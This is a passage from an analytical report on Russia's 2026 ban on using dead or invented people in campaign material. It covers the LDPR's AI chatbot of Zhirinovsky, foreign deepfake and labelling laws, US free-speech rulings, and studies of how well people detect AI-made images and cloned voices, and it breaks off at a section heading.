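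A narrower version of the argument holds up better. A living supporter can refuse to appear, and journalists can ask her why she agreed, whereas a dead politician can't object to the party that uses him and an invented family has no opinion of the candidate. This is a decent reason to treat living people differently from dead or invented ones.

Supporters also argue that deepfakes are getting harder to tell from authentic recordings. Ella Pamfilova of the Central Election Commission has made this point and called AI in campaigning a "growing challenge", www1.ru reports. Alexander Kharichev, who runs the presidential administration's department for monitoring social processes, expected AI to become an important part of campaigns and saw a growing risk of misleading material. Senator Vladimir Dzhabarov, who heads the upper house's commission on state sovereignty, warned that hostile actors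 were recruiting AI specialists to interfere in elections.

All three described a danger, but as reported, none of them defended a ban on dead or invented people, so their remarks support action against deepfakes more than this particular law. They also gave no figures. Ilinyh noted in March 2026 that the Central Election Commission had published no statistics on AI in campaigning, and that officials were monitoring for fakes but had not announced any results. Good figures may be hard to get because, according to Ilinyh, nobody can distinguish most AI-made campaign material from the rest.

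The ban does least to address Dzhabarov's concern. A foreign operative who wants to spread a provocative clip won't file a copy with an election commission or pay for it from an election fund. The people who file copies already follow the rules. Supporters could reply that the ban makes illegal material easier to spot, because a clip of a general endorsing a party is immediately suspect if the party has filed no form for him. This would help officials but do little for voters, who don't see the forms.

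The best argument for the rule is that it is simple. A commission applying a test of deception must decide whether a picture is false, whether voters would believe it, and perhaps whether the party wanted them to. Under the image rule, an official who sees a face on a leaflet only has to check whether it belongs to a candidate or whether there is a form. The Chelyabinsk dispute over one leaflet was still in the courts after the election, and a commission can't conduct that kind of inquiry for every leaflet in the last weeks of a campaign.

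A simple rule also leaves less room for favouritism. Officials who decide what is "misleading" could rule against the opposition's leaflets while allowing similar ones from the governing party. Critics of Russian elections have particular reason to take this argument seriously, given who appoints the country's election commissions.

However, the rule is simple only in the easy cases. Officials still have to use their judgement about silhouettes, monuments and the voices of cartoon animals, and they can favour a party in those decisions too. Because the rule is simple, it also bans harmless material. In Argumenty Nedeli's *Коммунистам запретили гордиться мертвым вождем* (2026), the political analyst Konstantin Kalachev adapts a line usually attributed to Lenin, calling the objection to the Lenin monument in Tyumen formally correct but in substance a mockery.

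### Romania's annulled election

Ilinyh cites Romania as an example of what unregulated AI can do to an election. The article says the country's Constitutional Court had to annul the 2024 presidential vote because of the opaque use of AI, which is partly right.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court upheld the result on 2 December. Two days later, Romania's president declassified intelligence reports describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu that involved thousands of accounts and paid influencers. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already started voting in the second round.

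The ruling, Decision No. 32, lists the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, in breach of electoral law, among the main irregularities. The judges gave equal prominence to undeclared campaign funding, noting that Georgescu had reported spending nothing. They also objected to the abuse of social media algorithms and to posts without the markings Romanian law requires on election advertising. They did not identify any deepfake or invented person that had misled voters.

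An image rule like Russia's would have made little difference to Georgescu's campaign. As a candidate, he could have appeared in as many videos as he liked, and the influencers could have signed consent forms. The rules that mattered were those on campaign funding and labelling advertisements, and Russia already had strict rules on who pays for campaign material.

The ruling is also a doubtful model because the court relied heavily on intelligence reports. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders cannot check it.

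Ilinyh's other example, from Indonesia, is more relevant but does not support the Russian approach. In 2025 Indonesia's Constitutional Court restricted candidates' use of AI because it could misrepresent how people look. The case concerned heavily altered pictures of the candidates. Russia's rule permits AI-generated pictures of candidates and bans those of almost everyone else. If the aim is to give voters an accurate idea of the candidates, the Indonesian court was right to focus on pictures of them.

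### The LDPR's use of Zhirinovsky

Critics object that the ban weakens some parties much more than others. The LDPR is the clearest example. While Vladimir Zhirinovsky was alive, his name headed the party's lists even in municipal elections, and the party had no other prominent figures or clear ideology that appealed to voters, according to Meduza's *A Russian Nostradamus to rival The Simpsons*. The party continued to feature him in its campaigns after his death.

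In June 2023 the LDPR presented a chatbot called "Zhirinovsky" at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum. The Moscow Times' *Russian Far-Right Party Unveils AI Chatbot of Deceased Leader* reports that the party had trained it on more than 18,000 hours of his speeches and interviews. The chatbot made predictions and answered questions in a close copy of his voice. At the launch it said Russia's victory in Ukraine was inevitable, and in a separate video it called Ukraine a swamp full of traitors.

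The Zhirinovsky chatbot is the best example supporters of the ban have. It gave new opinions in his voice about events after his death. He might well have agreed with them, since he was a fierce nationalist who had predicted the date of the invasion almost exactly. But he couldn't correct the chatbot if it got his views wrong, and the party could adjust what it produced.

Most of the party's other uses of Zhirinovsky involved no AI. At the LDPR's congress in December 2024, screens showed photographs and videos of him, and cardboard cutouts of him stood in the lobby. Leonid Slutsky, his successor, ran for president in 2024 on the slogan "Zhirinovsky's mission lives on". The party relied especially on Zhirinovsky's old predictions, and an insider told Meduza that, as with *The Simpsons*, you could find one for any situation.

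It's hard to say how many votes this won. In an April 2025 poll by VTsIOM, a pollster with links to the Kremlin, 95% of LDPR supporters said they trusted Zhirinovsky. Among all Russians the figure was 66%, up from 60% in the month he died. The Kremlin had told one official to lift the LDPR into second place in one region. He said that he flooded social media with Zhirinovsky's predictions and viral clips and that it worked, though he was speaking anonymously and about his own success.

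Slutsky came last of the four candidates in the presidential election despite the slogan, which suggests that Zhirinovsky's popularity does not transfer easily. A dead politician is also easy to trust, because he can no longer disappoint anybody. *Years After His Death, Vladimir Zhirinovsky Lives Rent-Free in Russians’ Heads* (Ivkina, 2026) reports that even Putin told party leaders in late September 2026 that "we certainly miss him".

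The LDPR can still use Zhirinovsky's name under the ban. Slutsky's slogan would still be lawful without a picture, and a printed prediction about the war probably would be too. But a quotation in which Zhirinovsky praised the LDPR might break the separate rule on statements about parties, because he can't consent to its use. When the party began its 2026 campaign, the business daily Vedomosti ran the headline *«Со Слуцким идут те, кто верят в Жириновского»* (2026), a quotation meaning "Those who believe in Zhirinovsky are going with Slutsky".

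The party also looked for another identity. Meduza's *Leonid Slutsky was promised second place in the September elections* (2026) reports that Slutsky had begun to present the LDPR as a party of security officials, including in its campaign materials. After the vote, the LDPR deputy Andrei Lugovoy told Vesti, the state broadcaster's news service, that he was satisfied with the result, which in his view proved that the party could manage without its founder (*В ЛДПР прокомментировали результат первых выборов в Госдуму без Жириновского*, 2026). A party official would probably say this even if the ban had hurt the party.

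### The KPRF's historical figures

The KPRF stands to lose more images than the LDPR but probably depends less on each one. Galimova lists Lenin, Stalin and the symbolic and folkloric figures the party has traditionally used. The KPRF has long cared about these figures. Its question about Stalin led the Central Election Commission to allow drawings in 2016, according to *The following has been established experimentally*, a post on Alexei Navalny's website.

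A picture of Lenin on a leaflet mainly shows voters that the party is communist, which it can still lawfully show with its name, the red flag or the hammer and sickle. A picture of Stalin is harder to replace, because it appeals to people who admire him and not just to people who want higher pensions. The party can still praise him in print, but a paragraph is a poor substitute for a portrait that a passer-by recognises in a second.

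Kalachev also argued that the Tyumen commission's interpretation cuts modern parties off from their ideological predecessors. This harms parties even if it doesn't change any votes, because they usually explain what they stand for partly by showing whom they admire. In most countries, a socialist party can print a picture of its founder without asking permission.

Part of this burden predates 2026, since the Supreme Court had already interpreted the old rule to cover dead people in its 2024 guidance. But Meduza, citing Kommersant, reports that the Tyumen objection was apparently the first time anyone had enforced that interpretation. If so, the guidance had burdened the parties very little until then.

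### How much the ban costs United Russia

The obvious reply to the objection is that the law applies to everybody. United Russia can't use images of Lenin either, and it loses some images it might want. Kalachev pointed out that, under the Tyumen commission's interpretation, the ban would cover images of monuments to Minin and Pozharsky, who led the army that drove Polish forces out of Moscow in 1612 and whom the state celebrates every November. A United Russia candidate also can't campaign with a portrait of a grandfather who fought in the Second World War, though Russians carry such portraits through the streets on Victory Day. The party can show a living veteran of the war in Ukraine who is standing for election, but not a soldier who died there.

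Still, United Russia loses less, because Putin, the politician its voters most admire, is alive and can now sign a consent form. The law therefore made him easier to use in campaigning, but it made Zhirinovsky harder to use because he is dead and cannot consent. New People is too young a party to have admired dead politicians it could have used.

The ban still lets the other parties campaign with their living leaders. This partly offsets the loss for the KPRF, whose leader since the 1990s, Gennady Zyuganov, is familiar to voters. It helps the LDPR less, because the pictures of Zhirinovsky were meant to hide the weakness of its current leader, Slutsky.

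A governing party also depends less on leaflets. Election officials count news about a candidate's activities outside his job as campaigning, but they leave much more room for news about his work. When a governor on United Russia's list opens a hospital, the evening news can show it without the coverage being treated as campaigning. A Communist candidate who holds no office has far fewer such opportunities. Russian law partly makes up for this by giving registered parties free airtime on state television, but what they broadcast in that time must follow the image rule.

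*Noch eine Scheinwahl in Russland* ("Another Sham Election in Russia"; Fischer, 2026) treats United Russia's victory as something the Kremlin has to organise. If Fischer is right, the image rule is a small disadvantage among much larger ones. It may matter more in the contest for second place, since the LDPR, the KPRF and New People were fairly close in the polls, according to Galimova.

Defenders of the law can also point out that LDPR deputies were among the bill's sponsors and that, according to www1.ru, all factions except the KPRF voted for it at the first reading. A party that expected the ban to do it serious harm would normally object.

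One Kremlin source told Meduza that the LDPR might have a future after Zhirinovsky's death if it agreed to exist on the Kremlin's terms, and Slutsky accepted such an arrangement. Ilya Gambashidze, the consultant who thought of the chatbot, was one of several the Kremlin had found for him. A leader so dependent on the presidential administration might support a bill that hurt his party. The image rule was also only a few paragraphs in a long package, so deputies' votes for the bill are a poor guide to what they thought of that part. The sponsorship shows that the LDPR accepted the rule, but it is weak evidence that the rule would not hurt the party.

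### Unequal effect and unequal intent

An unequal effect doesn't by itself make a rule unfair. A limit on campaign spending hurts rich parties most, and few people regard that as a reason to abolish it. A ban confined to deepfakes would also have hit the LDPR harder than its rivals, because the LDPR had built a talking copy of its founder. That burden would have been easy to defend, because it would have followed from the practice the law was meant to stop. The objection is strongest when the ban also covers an authentic photograph of Zhirinovsky, clearly presented as a picture of the party's late founder. Such a photograph deceives nobody, so the only justifications left are simplicity and the idea that leaflets should show people who can answer for themselves.

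To measure the ban's effect, researchers would need to know how often each party used images of dead people in its material before and after May 2026. Parties have to file copies of all their campaign material with the election commissions, so the records ought to exist. Researchers would also need to know whether those images win votes, for example from an experiment that showed otherwise identical leaflets with and without Zhirinovsky. Election results alone can't show the effect, because the ban applied to the whole country at once, leaving no region for comparison, and the LDPR had other problems. Meduza's sources said that the Kremlin had promised Slutsky second place and then stopped helping him, which could easily matter more than the loss of Zhirinovsky's image.

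Showing that the ban was intended to weaken some parties requires different evidence, such as drafts, minutes, testimony from people who wrote the clause, or a record of amendments that the majority rejected. The timing looks suspicious, because deputies introduced the bill seven months before a Duma election. The authorities also have a motive to weaken the Communists (KPRF). Verstka's *Kremlin scales back plans to bring 100 war veterans* (2026) reported in April that the authorities would try to push the party out of second place with the help of the LDPR and New People.

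But if the Kremlin wanted the LDPR to overtake the Communists, it had no reason to take away the LDPR's most popular figure. The image rule would fit better with a plan to promote New People, since it does that party almost no harm. Smolyakova, in *How Russia's Parliamentary Parties Are Preparing for the 2026 State Duma Elections*, notes that VTsIOM's polling had put New People in second place. It's easy to invent a motive after seeing who lost, though, and none of these accounts connects the change in the Kremlin's preferences to the image rule.

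Parliament may have added the words "fictional or deceased" without intending to harm any particular party. Courts had already extended the old rule to dead and invented people, and officials who wanted to avoid another dispute like the one in Chelyabinsk could have asked parliament to write both readings into the statute. On the present evidence, this is probably a better explanation than deliberate harm, but it doesn't explain why parliament made no exception for a party's founders or for public monuments. Evidence that a faction proposed such an exception and the majority voted it down would make the case for deliberate harm much stronger.

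Officials and courts can apply a law in a partisan way even if it was written without a partisan aim. In the same campaign, a court in Samara removed Mikhail Matveyev, a sitting Communist deputy, from the ballot after a rival candidate complained about copyright in Matveyev's leaflets. Meduza's *A Russian court disqualifies a sitting Communist deputy* (2026) reports that the complaint concerned Microsoft fonts and photographs, including some of Matveyev. Human Rights Watch's *Russia’s Supreme Court Bars Pro-Peace Party from Elections* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court barred Yabloko, a liberal party that called for peace in Ukraine, from the election. The lawsuit against Yabloko also included copyright claims about campaign material, along with allegations of foreign funding and extremism.

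Neither case involved the image rule, which carries a fine and the loss of the print run but not removal from the ballot. But both show that ordinary leaflet rules can end an opponent's campaign. Kommersant's *Юристы изучили практику «нормы-киллера» о снятии с выборов в канун ее 20-летия* (2026) reports on a study of 327 court decisions under a 20-year-old ground for removing candidates, which Russian lawyers call the "killer norm". Photographs and other images were the most common subject, at up to 38.7% of the disputes.

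To show bias, a study would have to break such cases down by party and compare how officials treated similar violations. The post on Navalny's website offers an anecdote from 2016. It alleges that the Moscow commission that banned an opposition candidate's cartoon of Putin had taken no notice when a United Russia candidate from the emergencies ministry drove to campaign events in a fire engine with its lights flashing. The author was a political opponent of both the commission and the party. A fair test of the image rule would be to look for United Russia leaflets from 2026 that showed a war memorial or a dead hero, and check whether the commissions objected to those as well.

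## Labels and narrower bans as alternatives

Parliament could have let parties use AI images with a label, or banned only those that deceive voters. Article 56 of the Basic Guarantees law already prohibited deceptive images, and a bill to permit labelled ones was pending in the Duma when deputies submitted the package that became the 2026 law.

### The bill to permit labelled images

Bill No. 993193-8 would have changed the law on Duma elections to let parties use AI-generated images of natural persons and to require a special mark on all material made with a neural network. Ilinyh argues that the dispute over the Communists' leaflet would never have arisen under such a rule, though the bill would not have applied to that regional election.

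The government gave the bill a negative opinion. The opinion doesn't bind the Duma, but a bill the government opposes has little chance of passing when United Russia holds a large majority. Ilinyh, who reports the opinion but not the government's reasons for it, expected the bill to fail in its existing form. There is no sign that it became law, and the law of May 2026 took the opposite approach.

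Ilinyh wanted labels but thought the bill was badly drafted. It left out regional and municipal elections and set no limits on whom a generator could depict. With a label, readers would know that a machine made the picture, but a real person who resembled the one depicted would still have no say. A workable bill would also have required consent, at least from recognisable people.

Ilinyh's own proposals go much further than the bill:

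- Every election law would get rules on AI, covering labels, limits on what campaigns may generate, and candidates' use of their own photographs and videos.
- Campaigns would notify the election commission in advance that they were using AI-generated material.
- A candidate or party that broke these rules could lose its registration.
- AI services would have to identify their users, and would be liable if they refused to give the authorities a violator's details.

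Advance notice would add little work for parties, because they already file a copy of everything they print. Cancelling a registration is a harsh penalty for a missing label, especially when officials would struggle to prove that AI made the picture.

The identification rule is the most troubling of the four. It would let the authorities trace anyone who generated a satirical picture of a governor, while a determined forger could avoid it by running a freely available model on a home computer. Ilinyh wants the state to block foreign services that refuse to cooperate, but accepts that Russia can't cut off access to them completely.

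### Russia's general labelling law

The Duma also considered a bill on compulsory labels for AI content in general, but in April 2026 its information policy committee recommended rejecting it. Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026) quotes the committee's deputy chairman, Anton Gorelikin, as saying, "We would have to label 90% of the entire internet". He added that scammers would not label anything. Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026) records that on 10 June the Duma rejected Bill No. 1069302-8, which would have required labels on AI-made video. Deputies considered the requirement hard to carry out, according to the trade publication Sostav's *Госдума отклонила законопроект об обязательной маркировке ИИ-контента* (2026).

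Gorelikin's objection about scale is fair for labelling the whole internet but weak for elections, because campaign material is a small category and election commissions already receive copies of it. His point about scammers applies to elections, but it counts equally against the image rule.

The government's wider bill on AI models had also included compulsory labels. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that by late June the bill only required developers and platforms to give users the option of adding a label. The Duma passed this version on 8 July, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *Госдума приняла закон о маркировке созданного ИИ контента* (2026), and Putin signed it later that month.

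The result is Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026. According to AEB, owners of large AI models must make it possible to embed a warning in the audio, video and image files the models produce. Websites and apps with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia must let people display a warning when they post such files, but the person posting decides whether to use the warning. Both duties begin on 1 March 2027, more than five months after the Duma election, and the authorities have not yet set specific penalties. Experts told the business broadcaster BFM that the measure might encourage self-regulation but would not by itself solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud (*Маркировку ИИ-контента в России сделают добровольной*, 2026).

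Four KPRF deputies went further on 17 August, introducing a bill that would require whoever provides access to a large AI model to mark everything people create or alter with it, in a format set by the government. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Контент, созданный фундаментальными моделями ИИ, предложили маркировать* (2026) names Mikhail Matveyev, the deputy whom the Samara court removed from the ballot, as one of the sponsors. RIA Novosti's *В Госдуму внесли проект о маркировке материалов, созданных с помощью ИИ* (2026) says the bill is meant to protect people from disinformation and reduce crime.

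Making providers responsible for marking files partly answers Gorelikin's objection, because a scammer who used a Russian service would get a marked file whether he wanted one or not. He could still crop out the mark or use a foreign model.

A working group of the presidential council on civil legislation drafted a different version, which would require users to label AI-generated material themselves. CNews's *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями* (2026) reports that the draft does not specify what happens to people who don't comply.

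| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bill No. 993193-8 | Marks on AI campaign material in Duma elections | Opposed by the government; no sign of adoption |
| Bill No. 1069302-8 | Labels on AI-made video | Rejected on 10 June |
| Law No. 243-FZ | An option for users to add labels | Signed; labelling rules start on 1 March 2027 |
| Bill No. 1317978-8 (KPRF) | Marks added by AI providers | Introduced on 17 August; no sign of a vote |
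| Working group's draft | Labels added by users | Draft only |

The 2026 labelling measures would leave the image rule as it is.

### Disclosure in Latvia and the European Union

Latvia permits AI in campaigns if voters are told about it. Its parliament, the Saeima, adopted the rule on 24 October 2024 after President Edgars Rinkēvičs proposed it. According to the Saeima's *Disclosure Required for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pre-Election Campaigns* (2024), an AI-made representation of a person or event that does not correspond to reality must be clearly and unambiguously labelled as produced by AI. The requirement covers only paid campaigning, so a voter who posts a joke picture without being paid doesn't need to label it. The same amendments banned campaigning from fake and anonymous social media accounts.

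The rule covers parties, candidates and any other campaigners, and the Corruption Prevention and Combating Bureau (KNAB) enforces it. KNAB may consult experts and prohibit a campaign that hides its use of AI. The rule applied to the parliamentary campaign that officially opened in June 2026. BB.LV's *Campaigning for the Saeima Elections Has Started* (2026) warned that unlabelled advertisements could also lead to fines.

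Latvia has at least tried to solve the detection problem. KNAB, its anti-corruption bureau, signed an agreement with two universities and a mathematics institute, which give opinions on whether a campaign has used AI. Experts can be wrong, and an opinion that arrives after polling day is of little use. But the agreement doesn't require voters to identify themselves to a chatbot, and the amount of paid advertising to check is manageable.

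Some countries specify how a label must appear, because a vague duty to disclose encourages tiny print. Israel's new law requires a notice at least 5% of the height of a printed item or image, Israel National News reports. In a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout, and audio must include it at the beginning and the end.

The European Union's rule covers much more than elections. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, not from 2027 as Ilinyh expected. For images and sound, its two main requirements are that companies providing AI systems mark the output in a form that software can read, and that organisations using the systems to make deepfakes disclose this to the audience. Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU revised the Act in July 2026, but the new prohibitions described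 in Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) mainly concern protecting children.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A lifelike video of a real minister clearly qualifies. A video of an invented pensioner probably doesn't, though it might if it shows her in a real place or at a real event. Satire and fiction need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. The exemption for people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes doesn't cover political parties.

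Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice combine several kinds of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The KPRF's bill would require something similar of Russian providers. However, the metadata is lost when someone takes a screenshot or prints a leaflet.

### Bans on deceptive fakes before an election

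The United States has no federal law on AI in campaign advertising, but 31 states have their own laws, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Most require a disclaimer, usually during the 90 days before an election. Colorado's rule begins 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election, and also requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when. States typically exempt news organisations, platforms and obvious satire.

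MultiState lists four states, Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas, that prohibit deceptive political deepfakes even when they carry a disclaimer. The 2019 Texas law is among the narrowest. A person commits an offence by creating a deepfake video and having it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must be made with intent to deceive and appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The law does not cover still pictures or sound recordings, which looks like an oversight now that voice cloning is cheap.

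Enforcement varies by state. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* notes that in most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue to have the advertisement taken down. California let anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can act.

South Korea has a stricter ban. Its parliament amended the election law in December 2023, in time for the general election the following April. For the 90 days before a vote, nobody may make, edit, distribute or post AI-generated sounds, images or videos for campaigning if people would find them hard to distinguish from reality. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (very roughly $7,000 to $35,000). Before that period, campaigners can use the same material if they label it.

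The Korean law requires less proof than the Texas law. A prosecutor only has to show that the content looks or sounds real, not that it is false or that its maker meant to deceive anybody, so an obvious cartoon is still allowed. The Korean law also has no exception for candidates who want AI versions of themselves. Yoon Suk-yeol used a lifelike avatar in his successful presidential campaign in 2022, which the current law would forbid in the 90 days before an election.

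### Brazil's ban on deepfakes

Brazil's rule is the closest to Russia's. The Superior Electoral Court, which writes detailed regulations for Brazilian elections, adopted it in 2024. The rule prohibits synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, "living, dead or fictitious", to help or harm a candidacy. The ban applies even if the person has authorised the content. A candidate who breaks it can lose their registration or, if elected, their seat.

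The court added more restrictions for the October 2026 general election. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody could publish or pay to promote new AI-made content that altered the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. This makes sense because a fake released on the last evening may mislead voters before anyone can answer it.

Although the two bans are worded similarly, Russia mainly restricts who can appear in campaign material, while Brazil restricts the use of software to make a person appear to speak or act. Brazil's ban on living, dead and fictitious people covers only synthetic audio and video. A still picture made with AI is lawful there if it carries a prominent notice and doesn't spread falsehoods, and an ordinary photograph of a dead president needs no notice.

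Brazil's ban on fictitious people also shows that such bans are not limited to governments trying to weaken their opponents. Its court could defend the ban by arguing that a synthetic crowd of grateful patients is as misleading as a forged endorsement from a real doctor.

### American courts and free speech

American judges have raised the main objection to narrower bans. The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. When a law restricts such speech because of its content, the government normally has to prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. False statements can also be protected. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals, partly because the government could have exposed the lies by publishing a list of the real winners.

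California lost the first major cases, including a challenge to AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI content about candidates. The satirist Christopher Kohls sued after making a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law because it was probably too broad. The law allowed satire with a label, but the label had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Mendez left in place a more modest duty to announce AI use in audio-only material, which suggests that he did not object to labels as such.

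A companion law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down in August 2025, in a case that Elon Musk's company X had joined. He relied on the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, so the decision leaves largely open whether a state may punish the person who makes the fake. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* adds that a Hawaiian law has also been struck down over its treatment of satire.

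Minnesota's law, which is still in force, makes it a crime to knowingly spread deceptive synthetic media to influence voters in the run-up to an election (aiforlawyers, *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*). Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked the courts to suspend the law, but a federal appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal in February 2026 (MLex, *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal*, 2026). X had already failed to win an early ruling in December 2025, because the judge found that the company had not shown the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

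These decisions offer limited support for deepfake bans, because neither establishes that the ban is compatible with the First Amendment. The appeals court decided only that the lower court had acted within its discretion in refusing emergency relief, and X lost on whether it had the right to sue.

In the most recent ruling, in September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that Montana's deepfake law probably violates the First Amendment. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a political committee sued after the state accused it of breaking the law. The order protects only that committee and a former legislator (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*), so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

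This ruling is more relevant here than the others because Montana had chosen the milder option. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. A rule that covers only attacks is harder to defend than a neutral one, since it burdens a candidate's critics but doesn't restrict flattering fakes. Requiring labels on all political advertisements with AI-generated content might therefore do better in court, but no American ruling described here guarantees it.

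These First Amendment cases don't make the Russian rule unlawful in Russia, but the objection about satire still applies there. A party that wants to mock a minister with a caricature needs the minister's written consent, even if it labels the picture as a joke. Even a ban on realistic fakes of candidates is suspect by American standards, and the Russian rule is much broader.

### Comparison with the Russian rule

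| Rule | Must the content deceive or look real? | Do invented people count? | Does consent or a label make it lawful? | Who is bound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia, 2026 | No | Yes | Consent from adult citizens who qualify; a label never does | Those who order, make or distribute campaign material |
| Latvia | It must not correspond to reality | Probably | A label does | Anyone who campaigns for pay or buys advertising |
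| EU | Yes, it must falsely appear authentic | Mostly not | A label does | AI providers and professional users |
| Texas | Yes, with intent to deceive | No | No | Anyone who makes a fake video and has it published |
| South Korea | It must be hard to tell from reality | Yes, if lifelike | Only a label, and only before the last 90 days | Everyone |
| Brazil | No, for audio and video | Yes | No, for audio and video; still images need a label | Campaigners and platforms |

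Because the Russian rule has no test of deception, it covers even an ordinary photograph of a Lenin monument or of Zhirinovsky, which none of the five foreign rules would. Officials need more judgement to apply the Texan or European test than to apply the Russian rule. A label rule like Latvia's requires less judgement than those two tests, because the main question is the factual one of whether the campaign used AI to show something unreal.

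The laws differ most on invented people. Texas leaves them out because its offence protects real people from forgery. South Korea and Brazil include them, but only if they appear in a form that could pass for real or in synthetic audio or video. Because the Chelyabinsk leaflet was a still drawing in an obviously artificial style, it would probably have been lawful under all five foreign rules, with at most a label needed in Latvia and Brazil.

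Russia requires consent, which protects the person whose face or voice a campaign wants to use, but not a label, which would inform voters. This makes its rule more permissive than most of the others in one respect, because a candidate can publish a lifelike AI video of himself without a label, subject to the older ban on misleading images. Latvia and the EU would generally require a label on such a video. South Korea would ban it in the last 90 days before an election, and Brazil would ban it at any time.

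Foreign laws would restrict the synthesised voice of Zhirinovsky more than the leaflet. Brazil would ban it outright, and South Korea would ban it close to an election if it sounded real. Latvia would allow it in paid campaigning with a label. A Russian law modelled on Latvia's would therefore have let the LDPR keep using its founder's voice if it told listeners that the voice was AI-generated. Experiments can test whether such a label changes what listeners believe.

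How much a ban or labelling rule affects the worst fakes depends on whom it binds. The Russian rule works mainly through parties, printers and broadcasters, whom the commissions can identify. South Korea's rule covers everyone, including anonymous supporters, but the police still have to find them. Brazil makes platforms share responsibility for removing unlawful fakes, which covers material whose author is unknown but also gives platforms a reason to delete lawful posts when they are unsure.

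## Whether fake images and voices mislead voters, and whether labels help

Supporters of the ban argue that deepfakes are getting harder to tell from authentic recordings. Experiments largely support this, and also show that a fake can damage a politician's reputation. They provide less evidence that a fake video is more dangerous than a written lie. Labels weaken the effect of a fake but don't remove it.

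### Telling fakes from real people

Most detection experiments show people one item at a time and ask whether it is real or AI-made, so someone who guesses will get about half right.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults on silent clips of everyday scenes. Each person saw nine real videos and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and on average got 62.5% right. Before starting, participants had expected to get about 62% right, but they overestimated how they ranked against other people by almost 13 percentile points on average.

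Whether viewers can spot a fake video seems to depend a lot on how it was made. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 viewers 36 silent clips, half of them real, and the viewers judged 60% correctly. They recognised 79% of the AI clips that animated a still picture, but only 43% of those generated from a written description, the method a campaign would probably use to create a fictional family. The last two figures each come from only six clips, so a couple of unusually good fakes could explain much of the gap.

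Results for still pictures vary much more:

- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy among 165 web users, after deliberately choosing difficult Midjourney pictures.
- In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants identified only 20% of the faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic.
- *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large web experiment with portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants judged about 85% of both the real and the AI portraits correctly, according to a reanalysis in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

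The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference. A party that wants a convincing leaflet will also pick its best picture, so the lower figures may better indicate how voters would do against a determined campaign. Participants' age matters too. In the portrait experiment, people in their sixties scored 66%, although there were only 79 of them. Older people vote more than younger ones in Russia, as in most countries, so an average from a young sample may overstate how well voters would do.

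Practice helps a little. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites an experiment in which accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after participants studied typical flaws in AI-generated faces. Knowing that a fake is present may not help at all. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which only 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

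Fake voices are at least as hard to recognise as fake images. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used commercial software to copy 40 people's voices from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty British listeners compared the clones with real recordings, and the clones could sound just as real to them. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from both sets, which took away some clues listeners would normally have.

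Voice clones often sound like the particular person they copy, which is harder than just sounding human. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports an experiment in which listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, the typical listener answered yes 83% of the time. For two real clips of different but similar voices, the figure was 11%.

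The LDPR could almost certainly use its archive of Zhirinovsky's speeches to make a voice that Russians would recognise as his. Listeners who know he is dead might still wrongly assume that he once said anything it was made to say.

### Deepfakes compared with written falsehoods

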